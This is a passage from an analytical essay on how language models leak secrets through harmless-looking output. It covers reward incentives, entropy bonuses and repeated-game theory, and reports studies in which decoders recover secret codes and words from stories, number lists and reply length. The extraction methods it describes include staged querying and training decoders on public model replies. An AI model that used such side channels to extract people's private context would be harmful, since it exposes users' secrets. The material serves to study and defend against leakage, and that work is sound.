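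Here the equally good models correspond to the permitted behaviours, and the seed, or starting value, partly acts as a scheduler. The match is loose, because D'Amour and colleagues were mostly interested in what happens when the data change, while the assistant's open choice arises in ordinary conversations. But in both cases the developers' criteria leave the outcome open, and something they didn't choose for that purpose determines it.

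The random seed affects language models unevenly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions first became more similar, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster and the smaller ones never did, so scale may remove some of the arbitrary differences between seeds. The models agreed more on frequent tokens and function words than on rare tokens and content words. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews earlier work that found substantial variation between seeds in fine-tuning the language model BERT, mostly stable behaviour with a few outliers in training from scratch, and evidence that a model can retain identifiable traces of its seed.

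There is less evidence about how the random seed affects behaviour. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that this effect was largely unexplored and that few studies compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Results from the three Greek-reasoning models suggest that the effect can be large for some behaviours and absent for others in the same runs.

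Variation between seeds isn't a leak, however. A pipeline that produces "always A" with one seed and "always B" with another has settled the open choice arbitrarily, and both models keep the client's secret. McIver and Morgan's secure specification, "always set l to 0, or always set l to 1", has this form. A model leaks only if it treats sellers with a rival offer differently from sellers without one, and running several models on the same inputs can't detect that.

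## Why would optimisation make a permitted choice depend on a secret?

If replies A and B earn exactly the same reward, training does not favour an assistant that hides h over one that reveals it. But rewards are rarely exactly equal. Suppose a cool "Thank you" (A) raises the final price very slightly when the client has a rival offer, because the buyer senses that she should hurry, and a warmer "Many thanks" (B) raises it very slightly when there is no rival. A policy that can see h then earns the most by sending A for clients with a rival offer and B for the others, which reveals the secret.

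### An informed choice never earns less

Let R(h, a) be the average reward for reply a when the secret is h, and P(h) the share of clients with that secret. A policy that ignores h can do no better than the best single reply. (Mixing replies at random earns an average of what they earn separately.) A policy that sees h can pick the best reply for each value of h, and it earns at least as much:

Σ_h P(h) max_a R(h, a) ≥ max_a Σ_h P(h) R(h, a)

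To prove this, let a* be the best single reply. For each h, the best reply for that h earns at least as much as a*, so the same is true on average over h. The difference between the two sides is the average amount by which a* falls short of the best reply for each h. No shortfall is negative, so the two sides are equal only if a* is the best reply for every h that occurs. Otherwise, every optimal policy depends on the secret.

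Decision theorists know this inequality as a result about the value of information. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms credits I. J. Good with the standard proof, published in 1967, and reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s. The result explains why a decision-maker should never turn down free evidence that might be relevant. Skyrms notes that it assumes, among other things, that getting the evidence doesn't affect anything the decision depends on. His example of a violation is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. For the assistant, this means assuming that using h doesn't change how buyers treat the client, which is true as long as no buyer has noticed the habit.

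### A full bit for 0.005 of reward

Suppose the reply that suits h earns 1.00, the other earns 0.99, and h is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An assistant that ignores h earns 0.995 on average, and one that uses it earns 1.00. For a gain of 0.005, the second assistant reveals one full bit in every first reply. A perfect optimiser would still use h if the gain were only 0.000005, and each first reply would still reveal the full bit.

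The problem gets worse as the assistant has more permitted choices. If it can choose among n wordings, and their rewards for h = 0 and h = 1 are unrelated random numbers, the same wording will be best in both cases only one time in n. Real rewards are correlated, since a reply that suits one kind of seller usually suits the other nearly as well. But with thousands of acceptable wordings, it is still unlikely that one of them is the best for every seller.

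*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for this kind of dependence, using a diagram of which variables influence which. A variable has a "response incentive" if all optimal policies respond to it. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this imagined population, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade, while gender has no effect on grades. Every optimal predictor may then respond to race even though race is not one of its inputs, because the school carries information about race.

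Similarly, deleting the sentence about the rival offer from the client's brief may not protect h, because the policy could infer h from the client's deadline or asking price and would then have the same reason to use it. Everitt and colleagues would redesign the predictor by removing its access to the high school. A similar remedy would badly impair a negotiating assistant, which needs deadlines and asking prices. Their diagrams also show only whether an incentive can exist, not how strong it is, so a gain of 0.005 looks the same as a gain of 0.5.

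### Paying the policy to be random

Many training methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. For each h, the policy then maximises

Σ_a π(a | h) R(h, a) − t Σ_a π(a | h) ln π(a | h)

where t is the weight of the bonus. The solution makes π(a | h) proportional to exp(R(h, a)/t), the formula that governs sampling from a language model, with rewards in place of scores. With rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, it gives:

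| Weight t | Probability of the better reply | Average reward | Leakage per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.9952 | 0.002 bit |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.9973 | 0.16 bit |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 1.0000 | 0.999 bit |

The leak depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to t. As long as t is well above the gap, halving t roughly quadruples the leak.

A buyer can combine small leaks if the same h influences many replies. At t = 0.01, she can find h about 95% of the time by taking a majority vote over 11 replies. At t = 0.1, she needs about 1,100 replies for the same accuracy. One flat sale wouldn't involve that many, but an assistant that answers all of somebody's mail might send them.

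An operator can also easily undo the bonus by lowering the sampling temperature, because sampling at temperature T multiplies the bonus's effective weight by T. For example, sampling the model from the top row at temperature 0.01 gives the leakage in the bottom row.

A larger bonus protects h better, but it also evens out the probabilities in every other choice. At t = 0.1, a thousand forbidden replies, each with a reward of 0, would together make up about 2.3% of the assistant's replies.

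*Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) found that an ordinary entropy bonus hid a secret poorly. An observer with unreliable sensors tried to work out whether an agent had ended in a secret state, and the agent had to earn a total reward of at least 0.3. With the ordinary bonus, the observer's remaining uncertainty stayed below 0.4 bits out of a possible one bit, however large the bonus's weight, and at weights of 0.03 or more the agent earned too little reward. A policy trained to keep the observer uncertain reached 0.930 bits and still met the reward requirement. That policy could exploit the noise in the observer's sensors, whereas the ordinary bonus takes no account of what the observer can see.

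Randomising also reveals the order of the agent's preferences. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024), the secret is the reward function, and the agent acts as randomly as it can while earning a required minimum reward. The paper proves that an observer who knows how often the agent takes each action in each situation can recover a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, whatever the minimum. The two replies illustrate why, since the better one is still more frequent at any finite t.

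### Ties

If the two replies earn exactly the same reward, the entropy bonus discourages the policy from depending on h, because the optimum is then an even split for both kinds of client. Without the bonus, every way of choosing between the replies is optimal, and reinforcement learning does not, on average, push the policy in any direction. So if the policy favoured A for clients with rival offers when training began, it may still do so at the end.

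A language model is likely to begin with such leanings, because it has learned from a great deal of text in which people who have other options write a little more coolly. When the reward favours neither "Thank" nor "Many", whatever the brief has made active in the network can tip the choice. That may well be the secret, particularly if the instructions have just told the model not to mention it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, suggest this kind of tie-breaking as one reason larger language models leaked more in their tests.

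Everitt and colleagues distinguish between what incentives require and what they allow. In the grades example, no optimal predictor needs to use gender, but one that receives gender as an input could still treat men and women differently without losing accuracy. Likewise, making the two replies equally rewarding doesn't remove the assistant's habit, even though it removes the incentive for it.

### When hiding pays

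A buyer who knows the habit will react to it, and then using the secret can cost more than it earns. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed this situation in the early 1960s, in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents their model through small two-player examples in which one player gains what the other loses. A fair coin picks one of two states, a or b, and only the first player learns which. They then play the same game repeatedly. In each round the informed player picks Top or Bottom while the other, the observer, picks Left or Right, and each then sees the other's choice. Both care about their long-run average payoff.

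In the example that matters most here, the informed player's payoffs are

- [[1, 0], [0, 0]] in state a
- [[0, 0], [0, 1]] in state b

with Top as the first row and Left as the first column. He wins 1 in state a if the players pick Top and Left, and in state b if they pick Bottom and Right.

An informed player who uses what he knows picks Top in state a and Bottom in state b. He wins half the time in the first round, but his move reveals the state to the observer. From then on she picks Right in state a and Left in state b, and he never wins again. If he instead ignores the state and tosses a coin to choose his move in every round, he earns 1/4 a round on average, whatever she does. Over N rounds, using the secret earns 1/2 in total on average and hiding it earns N/4, so hiding it earns more from the third round on.

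A milder habit fails in the same way, but more slowly. Suppose he picks the row that suits the state 73% of the time, like the assistant at t = 0.01, and the observer knows this and responds as well as she can. He earns about 0.37 in the first round and stays ahead of the coin-tosser for three rounds, but falls behind by the fourth. By the twelfth he earns about 0.035 a round. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, explain the optimum by the same reasoning, that a slight bias gives a temporary advantage followed by lasting losses.

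If both players know which round is the last, the secret is safe to use in that round, because the observer has no later round in which to exploit it. Hiding the secret until then earns 1/4 more than hiding it throughout. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) reports Aumann and Maschler's upper bound on such gains, which is a constant times the square root of the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds therefore raises the bound only tenfold, and the gain per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

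It would be convenient if an observer who exploits leaks always made hiding the best policy, but two of Renault's other examples show that she doesn't. In one, the informed player can only lose. He has a safe row in each state, Top in a and Bottom in b, and picking the other row exposes him to a loss of 1. If he always picks the safe row, the observer learns the state and can do nothing with it. In the other example, the best strategy is to leak a little, once. The informed player settles on Top or Bottom for the whole game, and chooses Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. The observer's belief that the state is a moves from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4, which is a leak of about 0.19 bit. His average payoffs in the long run are:

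| Payoffs in state a | Payoffs in state b | Hide | Reveal fully | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | 1/4 | 0 | hide: 1/4 |
| [[0, 0], [0, −1]] | [[−1, 0], [0, 0]] | −1/4 | 0 | reveal: 0 |
| [[4, 0, 2], [4, 0, −2]] | [[0, 4, −2], [0, 4, 2]] | 0 | 0 | reveal partly: 1 |

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all three. Let p be the probability the observer assigns to state a, and let u(p) be what the informed player earns per round if he hides the state from an observer with that belief. If he reveals something about the state, her belief moves to one of several values whose average is still p, and he earns the average of u over those values. Revealing something is worthwhile only if a straight line between two points on the graph of u passes above the graph at p. The most he can secure per round in the long run is therefore the height at p of the lowest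 concave curve that is nowhere below u.

In the first game u(p) = p(1 − p), which is concave, so the informed player hides the state. In the second, u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is convex, so he reveals it fully. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) finds similar behaviour when the state can change during play. The informed player reveals nothing at some beliefs, and elsewhere he splits the observer's belief to avoid beliefs that give him low payoffs. The theorem is about long-run average payoffs, and *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) notes that such a game may have no value when payoffs are totalled in other ways.

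The same test applies to the sale of the flat, although a sale isn't strictly zero-sum. Suppose the client's reward is 0.90 if the buyer is sure there is no rival and 1.00 if she is sure there is one. An assistant that reveals h then earns 0.95 on average from the buyer's reaction. If she bids cautiously when unsure, and the reward at even odds is therefore 0.98, hiding h is worth 0.03, far more than the 0.005 gained by choosing the more suitable reply. If the reward at even odds is 0.95, hiding h is worth nothing, and the 0.005 favours the leak. The buyer exploits what she learns in both cases, but this protects the client only in the first, where leaking lowers the average reward.

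Training can produce the protective effect only if the simulated buyers know the assistant's habit. Renault points out that the observer can't update her belief without knowing the informed player's strategy. Simulated buyers who follow a fixed script, or who meet the assistant once and forget it, will not lower their bids when they receive B, and the assistant will learn to collect its 0.005. *Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players* describes the same difference between opponents in a game where the opponent must use a move to see what the informed player did. Opponents who play only briefly never find this worthwhile, so the informed player can use his information without revealing it. A patient opponent looks now and then, and the informed player may earn strictly less.

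The loss from a leak must also reduce the reward. The agent that runs the water tank is rewarded for saving energy, so its score doesn't fall if a burglar listens to the valve and learns when the family is away. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, note that the observer's uncertainty can't be written as a penalty that adds up step by step, as ordinary reinforcement learning expects. A buyer who bids less once she has decoded h solves that problem, because her lower bids reduce the final price. An ordinary reward therefore protects a secret only if the training environment contains somebody who exploits the leak, and the exploitation reduces the policy's reward by more than using the secret increases it.

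Where developers can't simulate such a person, they can include the leak in the objective directly. Shi and colleagues maximise the observer's uncertainty, while *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) penalises policies whose actions disclose sensitive facts. Even then, the task may force some disclosure. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, a robot in a grid tried to hide which of three cells it had started from. The observer's uncertainty, which could be at most 1.58 bits, was high while the robot still moved at random. It fell to 1.01 bits once the robot had learned to reach its goals often enough, because every useful route passed her sensors.

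## Do language models let secrets shape harmless output?

So far, the case against the negotiating assistant rests on arithmetic and very short programs. Two 2026 studies tested commercial language models for the same behavior. Each put a secret in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it, and then asked for something unrelated, a short story in one study and mostly random numbers in the other. Someone who saw only that output could often recover some or all of the secret. How often depended heavily on the model and the task, and with some models a firmer instruction to keep the secret made it easier to recover.

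### A word that never appears

Holtzman and West gave a model a secret word, such as "violin", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. No story contained its secret word. They then showed a second model two stories written under different secret words, named one of the words, and asked which story was written under it. Random guessing would be right half the time. The second model often chose whichever story came first (DeepSeek did so 76% of the time when the researchers tried only one order), so they tested every pair in both orders to cancel this bias.

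A stricter instruction required the writing model to keep anyone from guessing the word and to write about something completely unrelated. The table gives the share of right answers under each instruction.

| Writing model | Told not to mention or hint | Told to actively hide |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
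| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Under the milder instruction, most models wrote stories related to their secret word. Opus, whose secret was "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Sonnet, whose secret was "violin", wrote about a heroine who finds a bow in a room of hanging instruments. A search for the secret word would find nothing in either story, though a strict reader might call the bow a hint.

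Nearly all the figures under the stricter instruction are far below 50%, which means the stories still leak information about the secret word. The reader usually picks the wrong story because the model has avoided its word so strongly that the other story seems closer to it. An observer who knows this can reverse her answer. With GPT-5.4 she would then be right 91% of the time, compared with 58% under the milder instruction. Measured this way, the stricter instruction also made the secret word easier to infer for Gemini, Grok and Sonnet, and slightly harder for Llama and Opus. Only DeepSeek ended up near chance.

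The observer has to know which instruction the model received to know whether to reverse her guess. Her task is also easy, since she only chooses between two stories. When the guesser had to name the word with no candidates to choose from, it succeeded once in 30 attempts with Grok's stories and never with Gemini's.

The percentages are also less certain than they look. Each comes from about 420 judgements, with each of 15 stories paired with the 14 others in both orders. Because the judgements reuse the same stories, a statistical test that treats them as independent overstates the certainty of the results. Holtzman and West repeated the experiment with two other sets of 15 words. With nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, Llama fell from 79% to 66% and Opus from 78% to 63%, so the highest figures partly reflect how distinctive words like "lighthouse" are. GPT-5.4 stayed below 50%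 with all three sets, which suggests that its tendency to write away from the word is real even under the milder instruction.

Short jokes leaked nothing. Opus told the same joke, about why scientists don't trust atoms, under four different secret words. A model that always tells the same joke, like an assistant that always sends reply A, leaves no choice for the secret to influence. Writing a story means choosing a setting, a hero, a name and a mood, and Holtzman and West think the most prominent thing in a short prompt is likely to influence each choice.

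Holtzman and West tested this idea with a decoy. The instructions gave the model a second word and told it to focus on that one instead, without mentioning either. The leak partly moved to the decoy, which readers could now detect 58% to 74% of the time. In 75 such stories, a guesser named the real word 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for the same story. Holtzman and West conclude that a model writes towards one concept at a time, but the numbers are too small to show that. If the two kinds of success were unrelated, one would expect the guesser to name both words in only about 1.4 stories, and in none about one time in five. There is better support for the claim that the decoy attracts some of the leakage.

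### Guessing a number from other numbers

If the secret is a number, researchers can measure how much of it leaks. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight commercial models a random code and told it to keep the code private. To check that the models obeyed, they first tried 160 times to get the code directly. Every attempt failed, including some that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. They then sent 18 kinds of ordinary request, such as asking for 20 random numbers as long as the code, a recipe with exact measurements, or the statistics of an invented ball game.

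They trained a decoder, a small language model that takes in a reply and predicts the code. They made its training data by giving the public version of each model a thousand random codes and recording its replies, much as the flat's buyer could hire the assistant herself and try it with both briefs. Collecting this data is cheap for short codes. Ten thousand queries, more than the two-digit attack needed, cost $134 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about $7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the resulting decoder works against everyone who uses that model. Decoders trained on shuffled codes did no better than guessing, so the real decoders' success did not come from a quirk of the procedure.

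With two-digit codes, the attack was nearly always right against the leakiest models. With four digits, it recovered 82% of the codes in full from Opus, where a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries. With eight digits, it did best against Gemini 3.1 Pro, getting 41% of digits right, compared with 10% by chance. The first digits leaked most. With the most revealing request, the decoder got the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's code right every time.

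The attack recovered 82% of Opus's codes by asking in stages. The attacker requests a hundred random four-digit numbers and uses them to predict the code's first digit, then requests a hundred numbers that begin with that digit to predict the second, and so on. Without the stages, the attack recovered 44% of Opus's codes. Asking in stages made the attack weaker against Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it recovered 23% of codes with the stages and 44% without them.

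The decoder could recover little about the secret two-digit code from the replies of GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast. The code has 100 possible values, or 6.64 bits of uncertainty. After decoding, 6.62 bits remained for GPT-5.4 nano and 6.52 for Grok 4.1 Fast, and more training data made no difference. For Opus, 4.18 bits remained.

Leakage depended as much on the request as on the model. Lists and grids of numbers the same length as the code produced most of it, while open-ended writing and multi-turn conversations produced almost none. This is compatible with Holtzman and West, whose models leaked in stories, because a secret can only influence choices to which it is relevant. The number 47 is relevant to many of the choices in writing a list of numbers but to few in writing a story, where more of the choices are about theme.

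A further test was closer to the assistant's choice between A and B. Fairoze and colleagues took 178 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, gave the models a single-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies, so the decoder had only the length, style and meaning of the text. A decoder using only meaning recovered Opus's digit 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. Another using only length recovered GPT-5.4's digit 41% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano's 26% of the time, even though nano's lists had revealed nothing. With 80 test episodes per model, each figure is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, but all are well above 10%. So a buyer may learn something about the client's secret from the length of a polite reply, even if no word in it is connected with the secret.

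The same study also tested secrets that are facts about a person. Providers store "memories" of their users so that the model can tailor its answers. The researchers gave Opus a random subset of 15 memories about one fictional user and set it routine tasks. They trained a classifier to tell from the finished text whether Opus had been given a particular memory. The classifier's advantage, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, was 0.319, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge model that looked for explicit repetition of the memory reached 0.058.

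In one example, the task was to write an email explaining a change in the user's productivity. One memory recorded four days' leave for a court case, which the email mentioned, and both methods detected this memory. The classifier also detected a memory that the user had read two books about adoption, although the email didn't mention adoption. An advantage of 0.319 still leaves many errors, and all the data concern one user profile, so this evidence is weaker than that from the codes, though it involves information closer to what people would want to keep private.

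Fairoze and colleagues also showed that attackers can extract much longer secrets by planting instructions in what a model reads than by only watching its replies.

I know of no exact replication of either study, but two other papers report leaks of the same kind.

 

In *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, attackers send only harmless queries and learn to interpret the replies with the help of a weaker model. They recovered hidden context in up to 80% of cases from models that handle images and text. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes how the other side in a negotiation can infer the limits of an agent's client from the sequence of offers, the pace of concessions and the time each response takes.

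### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues trace the leaks from lists of numbers to what they call suppression. A model that must protect 47 produces 47 less often than it otherwise would, and a decoder can notice the gap. They measure it as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

where P(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers the model writes, and P(uniform) is how often it would appear by chance, which is 1/100 for two digits. A value of 1 means that the model never writes the secret, and 0 means that it writes it at the chance rate. Opus scored 0.63, so its secret turned up at 37% of the chance rate.

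If suppression causes the leak, a decoder should recover only the protected number, even when the model's instructions contain others. The researchers placed several numbers of the same length in the context and protected one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the decoder recovered the protected number in 54% to 62% of cases, and the unprotected ones at roughly the chance rate of 1% or below. Gemini never wrote the protected number, and Opus wrote it 2 to 11 times less often than its neighbours.

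This test also shows that the leak can depend on what else is in the context. When the researchers put the secret in a file of personal notes with six other numbers, the recovery rate for two-digit codes fell from 38% to 3% for Opus and from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4, but stayed at 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A real assistant's context looks more like the cluttered file than like a bare secret code, so the headline results overstate the risk for some models.

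Models that suppress more should also leak more. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95, which would be very unlikely by chance. But the correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leakiest it drops to 0.50, and three models are too few for that figure to be informative. GPT-5.4 suppressed more than Opus (0.69 against 0.63) but leaked less than half as many bits. Suppression seems to separate models that leak from those that don't, but something else must determine how much a leaky model leaks.

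The most surprising test changed only the wording of the instruction to keep the secret. The figures are the fraction of digits in two-digit codes that the decoder got right, where chance is 0.10.

| Model | Long formal policy | Default instruction | One-line request | Note in a memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
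| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The formal policy forbade the model to output, paraphrase, encode or confirm the value, yet it produced the largest leak for four of the six models. The researchers trained the decoder only on replies under the default instruction, so some of the fall under casual wording may mean that the decoder missed leaks that followed a different pattern. That can't explain why Opus and GPT-5.4 leaked more under the formal policy than under the default instruction. Each cell also rests on only ten codes the decoder had not trained on, so small differences between cells deserve little weight.

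Telling a model not to mention something leaves a similar trace. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked small open models to describe a scene, such as a kitchen, and sometimes told them not to mention a certain thing, such as knives. The thing came up in 10% of descriptions when there was no instruction about it and in none when it was banned, so its absence is weak evidence of a ban. Descriptions written under a ban were also slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than those written without any instruction, as if the model were writing around it.

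The name comes from a finding in psychology that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not find the full effect. The concept was easiest to detect inside the network when the instruction asked the model to include it, harder when the instruction banned it, and hardest when nothing mentioned it. But Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found a rebound towards banned words right after the ban, which grew stronger when longer or related text followed.

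### Why "never output h" gives h away

One can prove that some leak of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the secret h is one of a set of values, and the model writes items from the same set, for example two-digit numbers. Consider two demands:

- The model never writes its own secret: P(output = h | secret = h) = 0 for every h.
- The output doesn't depend on the secret: for each item y, P(output = y | secret = h) is the same number q(y) whatever h is.

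Suppose the secret is y. The first demand makes the probability of writing y equal to 0, and the second makes it q(y), so q(y) = 0. This holds for every y in the set, so a model that meets both demands can never write any possible value of the secret, whatever its own secret is. A model that obeys the rule and sometimes writes two-digit numbers must therefore let its output depend on h.

The proof assumes nothing about training or how the model works, so it applies equally to a person making up a list of numbers. There are two ways to protect the secret. The writer can include no two-digit numbers for anyone, or can include the secret exactly as often as if it were someone else's. With the second approach, a model whose code is 47 will sometimes write 47 in a list, and a reviewer who reads that transcript will report a breach. In earlier examples, a rule about single runs failed to protect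 the secret, but here the rule makes protection impossible unless the model writes no two-digit numbers at all.

The leak per number can be tiny. The gentlest way to obey is to choose evenly among the other 99 values, and each number then reveals 0.0145 bit. But the numbers add up. Each one written rules itself out as the secret, and any particular wrong candidate survives n numbers with probability (98/99)ⁿ. The expected number of wrong candidates left is:

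| Numbers seen | Wrong candidates left, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 20 | 81 |
| 100 | 36 |
| 450 | 1 |
| 900 | 0.01 |

Five requests for a hundred numbers each are enough to leave the observer with the secret and perhaps one rival.

Avoiding exactly one value can't account for the longer codes, though. Leaving out one eight-digit code among a hundred million would change how often each first digit appears by too little to detect. Yet the decoder always got the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's code, so that model must avoid, or otherwise treat differently, many numbers that resemble its code. The default instruction may encourage this, because it also forbids hinting. Models also write a number piece by piece, so a model that avoids the first piece of its secret will avoid every number that starts the same way.

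Holtzman and West found the same effect in fiction. When told to actively hide its secret word, Sonnet wrote about lighthouse keepers for 10 or 11 of the 15 words, including "violin" and "copper". When the word was "lighthouse", it set its story in a hospital waiting room, so someone who had read a few of the other stories could have guessed the word.

The proof does not apply to the negotiating assistant's rule against mentioning other offers, because the rule bans the subject for every client, whether or not they have a rival offer. The proof would apply to a ban on naming the client's lowest acceptable price. The assistant has to name prices, so a buyer who knows the rule can rule out every price it names as the client's minimum.

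### Does training cause it?

A language model could acquire these habits in its initial training on text or in post-training. Fairoze and colleagues compared four stages of OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model, using a two-digit code as the secret. The decoder's remaining uncertainty about the code would be 6.64 bits if nothing leaked. It was 2.91 bits for the base model, before any post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered it by 0.98 bits, training on pairs of better and worse answers left it about the same, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it by another 0.52, to 1.37 bits.

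Post-training made the leak worse, but the base model already leaked 3.73 bits, about 70% of the final amount. The base and final versions may leak in different ways. A base model continues text, and a number that has just appeared in the text is likely to appear again. The base version may therefore leak its code by repeating it, and the final version by avoiding it. The remaining uncertainty doesn't distinguish these cases, because a decoder can exploit a number that appears too often as easily as one that appears too seldom. These results also come from a single model.

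An older comparison covers more models but involves no secrets. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave models openings such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", to which GPT-4o answered "eucalyptus leaves". They counted how often the mention of koalas pulled the answer towards koalas, compared with the same opening without that mention. A model that ignored the irrelevant detail would score 50%. Five base versions of Llama scored between 67% and 72%, and their instruction-tuned versions scored between 72% and 78%. Each tuned model scored higher than its base model, though for one pair the difference was not significant. As with OLMo, most of the effect was present before post-training, which increased it.

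Gonen and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards answers with more content, and that "eucalyptus leaves" seems more informative than "pizza". Post-training may also concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which would amplify slight preferences as lowering the temperature does. This fits their Llama results, where lower temperatures generally produced more leakage and temperature 0 produced the most, but they saw no clear trend in OpenAI's models.

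Leakage seems to depend on a model's size as well as its training. Holtzman and West found that leakage rose sharply with size within two families of models. In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) ran tests like the koala one on versions of Qwen2.5 with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. The smaller models leaked less overall, although some middle-sized ones leaked more than larger ones. Fairoze and colleagues found that models that users rate more highly leaked more, but they tested only eight models, and the result is no longer significant if either Opus or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is left out.

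None of these comparisons tests whether optimisation teaches a model to use a secret because doing so increases its reward. OLMo was rewarded for correct answers, and nothing suggests that a two-digit code in the instructions ever helped it earn a reward. The experiments fit better with a tie, where the secret influences a choice that the reward leaves open. Testing the value-of-information argument would require training one base model twice on the same practice sales, once with equal rewards for replies A and B and once with 0.01 more for the reply that suits h, and then measuring how well a buyer can infer h from each model's replies.

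## Which specifications hold under every refinement?

The rule "send A or B" has nine refinements, of which three keep the client's secret and six reveal it. A developer would prefer a rule whose refinements all keep it, so that nobody who narrows the rule, by hand or by training, can lose the secrecy on the way. Clarkson and Schneider worked out which requirements survive like this, and the answer is the subset-closed ones. If T and T′ are sets of runs, a hyperproperty H is subset-closed if

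T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T imply T′ ∈ H.

In words, if a system is acceptable, so is any system that can do only some of the same things.

The proof compares satisfying a requirement with refining it. For a trace property these are the same, since both mean that every run of the system is permitted. For a hyperproperty H they can differ. A system satisfies H if H permits its set of runs, but it refines H only if H also permits every subset of those runs. Satisfaction and refinement agree for all systems exactly when H is subset-closed, meaning that whenever H permits a set of runs, it also permits every subset of that set.

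The requirement "the buyer can receive the same replies whatever h is" fails this test, because its list includes the four-run rule but not six of that rule's refinements. A limit on the average response time over all runs also fails, since a builder could push the average over the limit by deleting fast runs. All trace properties pass, and so does any combination of requirements that each pass. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a medical system that must keep patients' records confidential and must eventually tell patients when somebody has read their records. The requirement to tell patients is a trace property, so the whole specification passes if the confidentiality requirement does.

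*Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) gives a test that needs only the requirement's formula, written with its quantifiers over runs at the front. (TLA is a logic used to describe systems and check their designs.) If every quantifier is "for all", refinement preserves the requirement, because whatever holds for all runs of a system, or for all pairs of runs, still holds when some runs are removed. If the formula also contains a "there is", the requirement is guaranteed in general only to carry over to an equivalent system. Generalized noninterference begins "for all t₁ and t₂ there is a t₃", so the test does not guarantee that refinement preserves it.

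### What a few runs can refute

A safety property is a trace property whose violation shows after finitely many steps and cannot be undone. For example, if a property forbids writing to the network after reading a file, a program that does so has violated it, whatever it does later. Clarkson and Schneider extend the idea to sets of runs. When a system violates a safety hyperproperty, or hypersafety, some finite set of unfinished runs is enough to establish the violation, and neither continuing those runs nor adding others can remove it.

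Every safety hyperproperty is subset-closed, so if T satisfies one, every refinement T′ of T does too. If T′ violated it, T′ would contain a set of runs whose beginnings together guarantee a violation. T contains every run in T′, so T would violate it as well.

Some of these requirements concern secrets. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a system that stores a secret in k pieces, all of which are needed to rebuild it. The system must never output all k pieces across its runs. A violation may not be visible in any single run, but a finite set of runs can prove it, and deleting runs cannot increase the number of pieces that get out.

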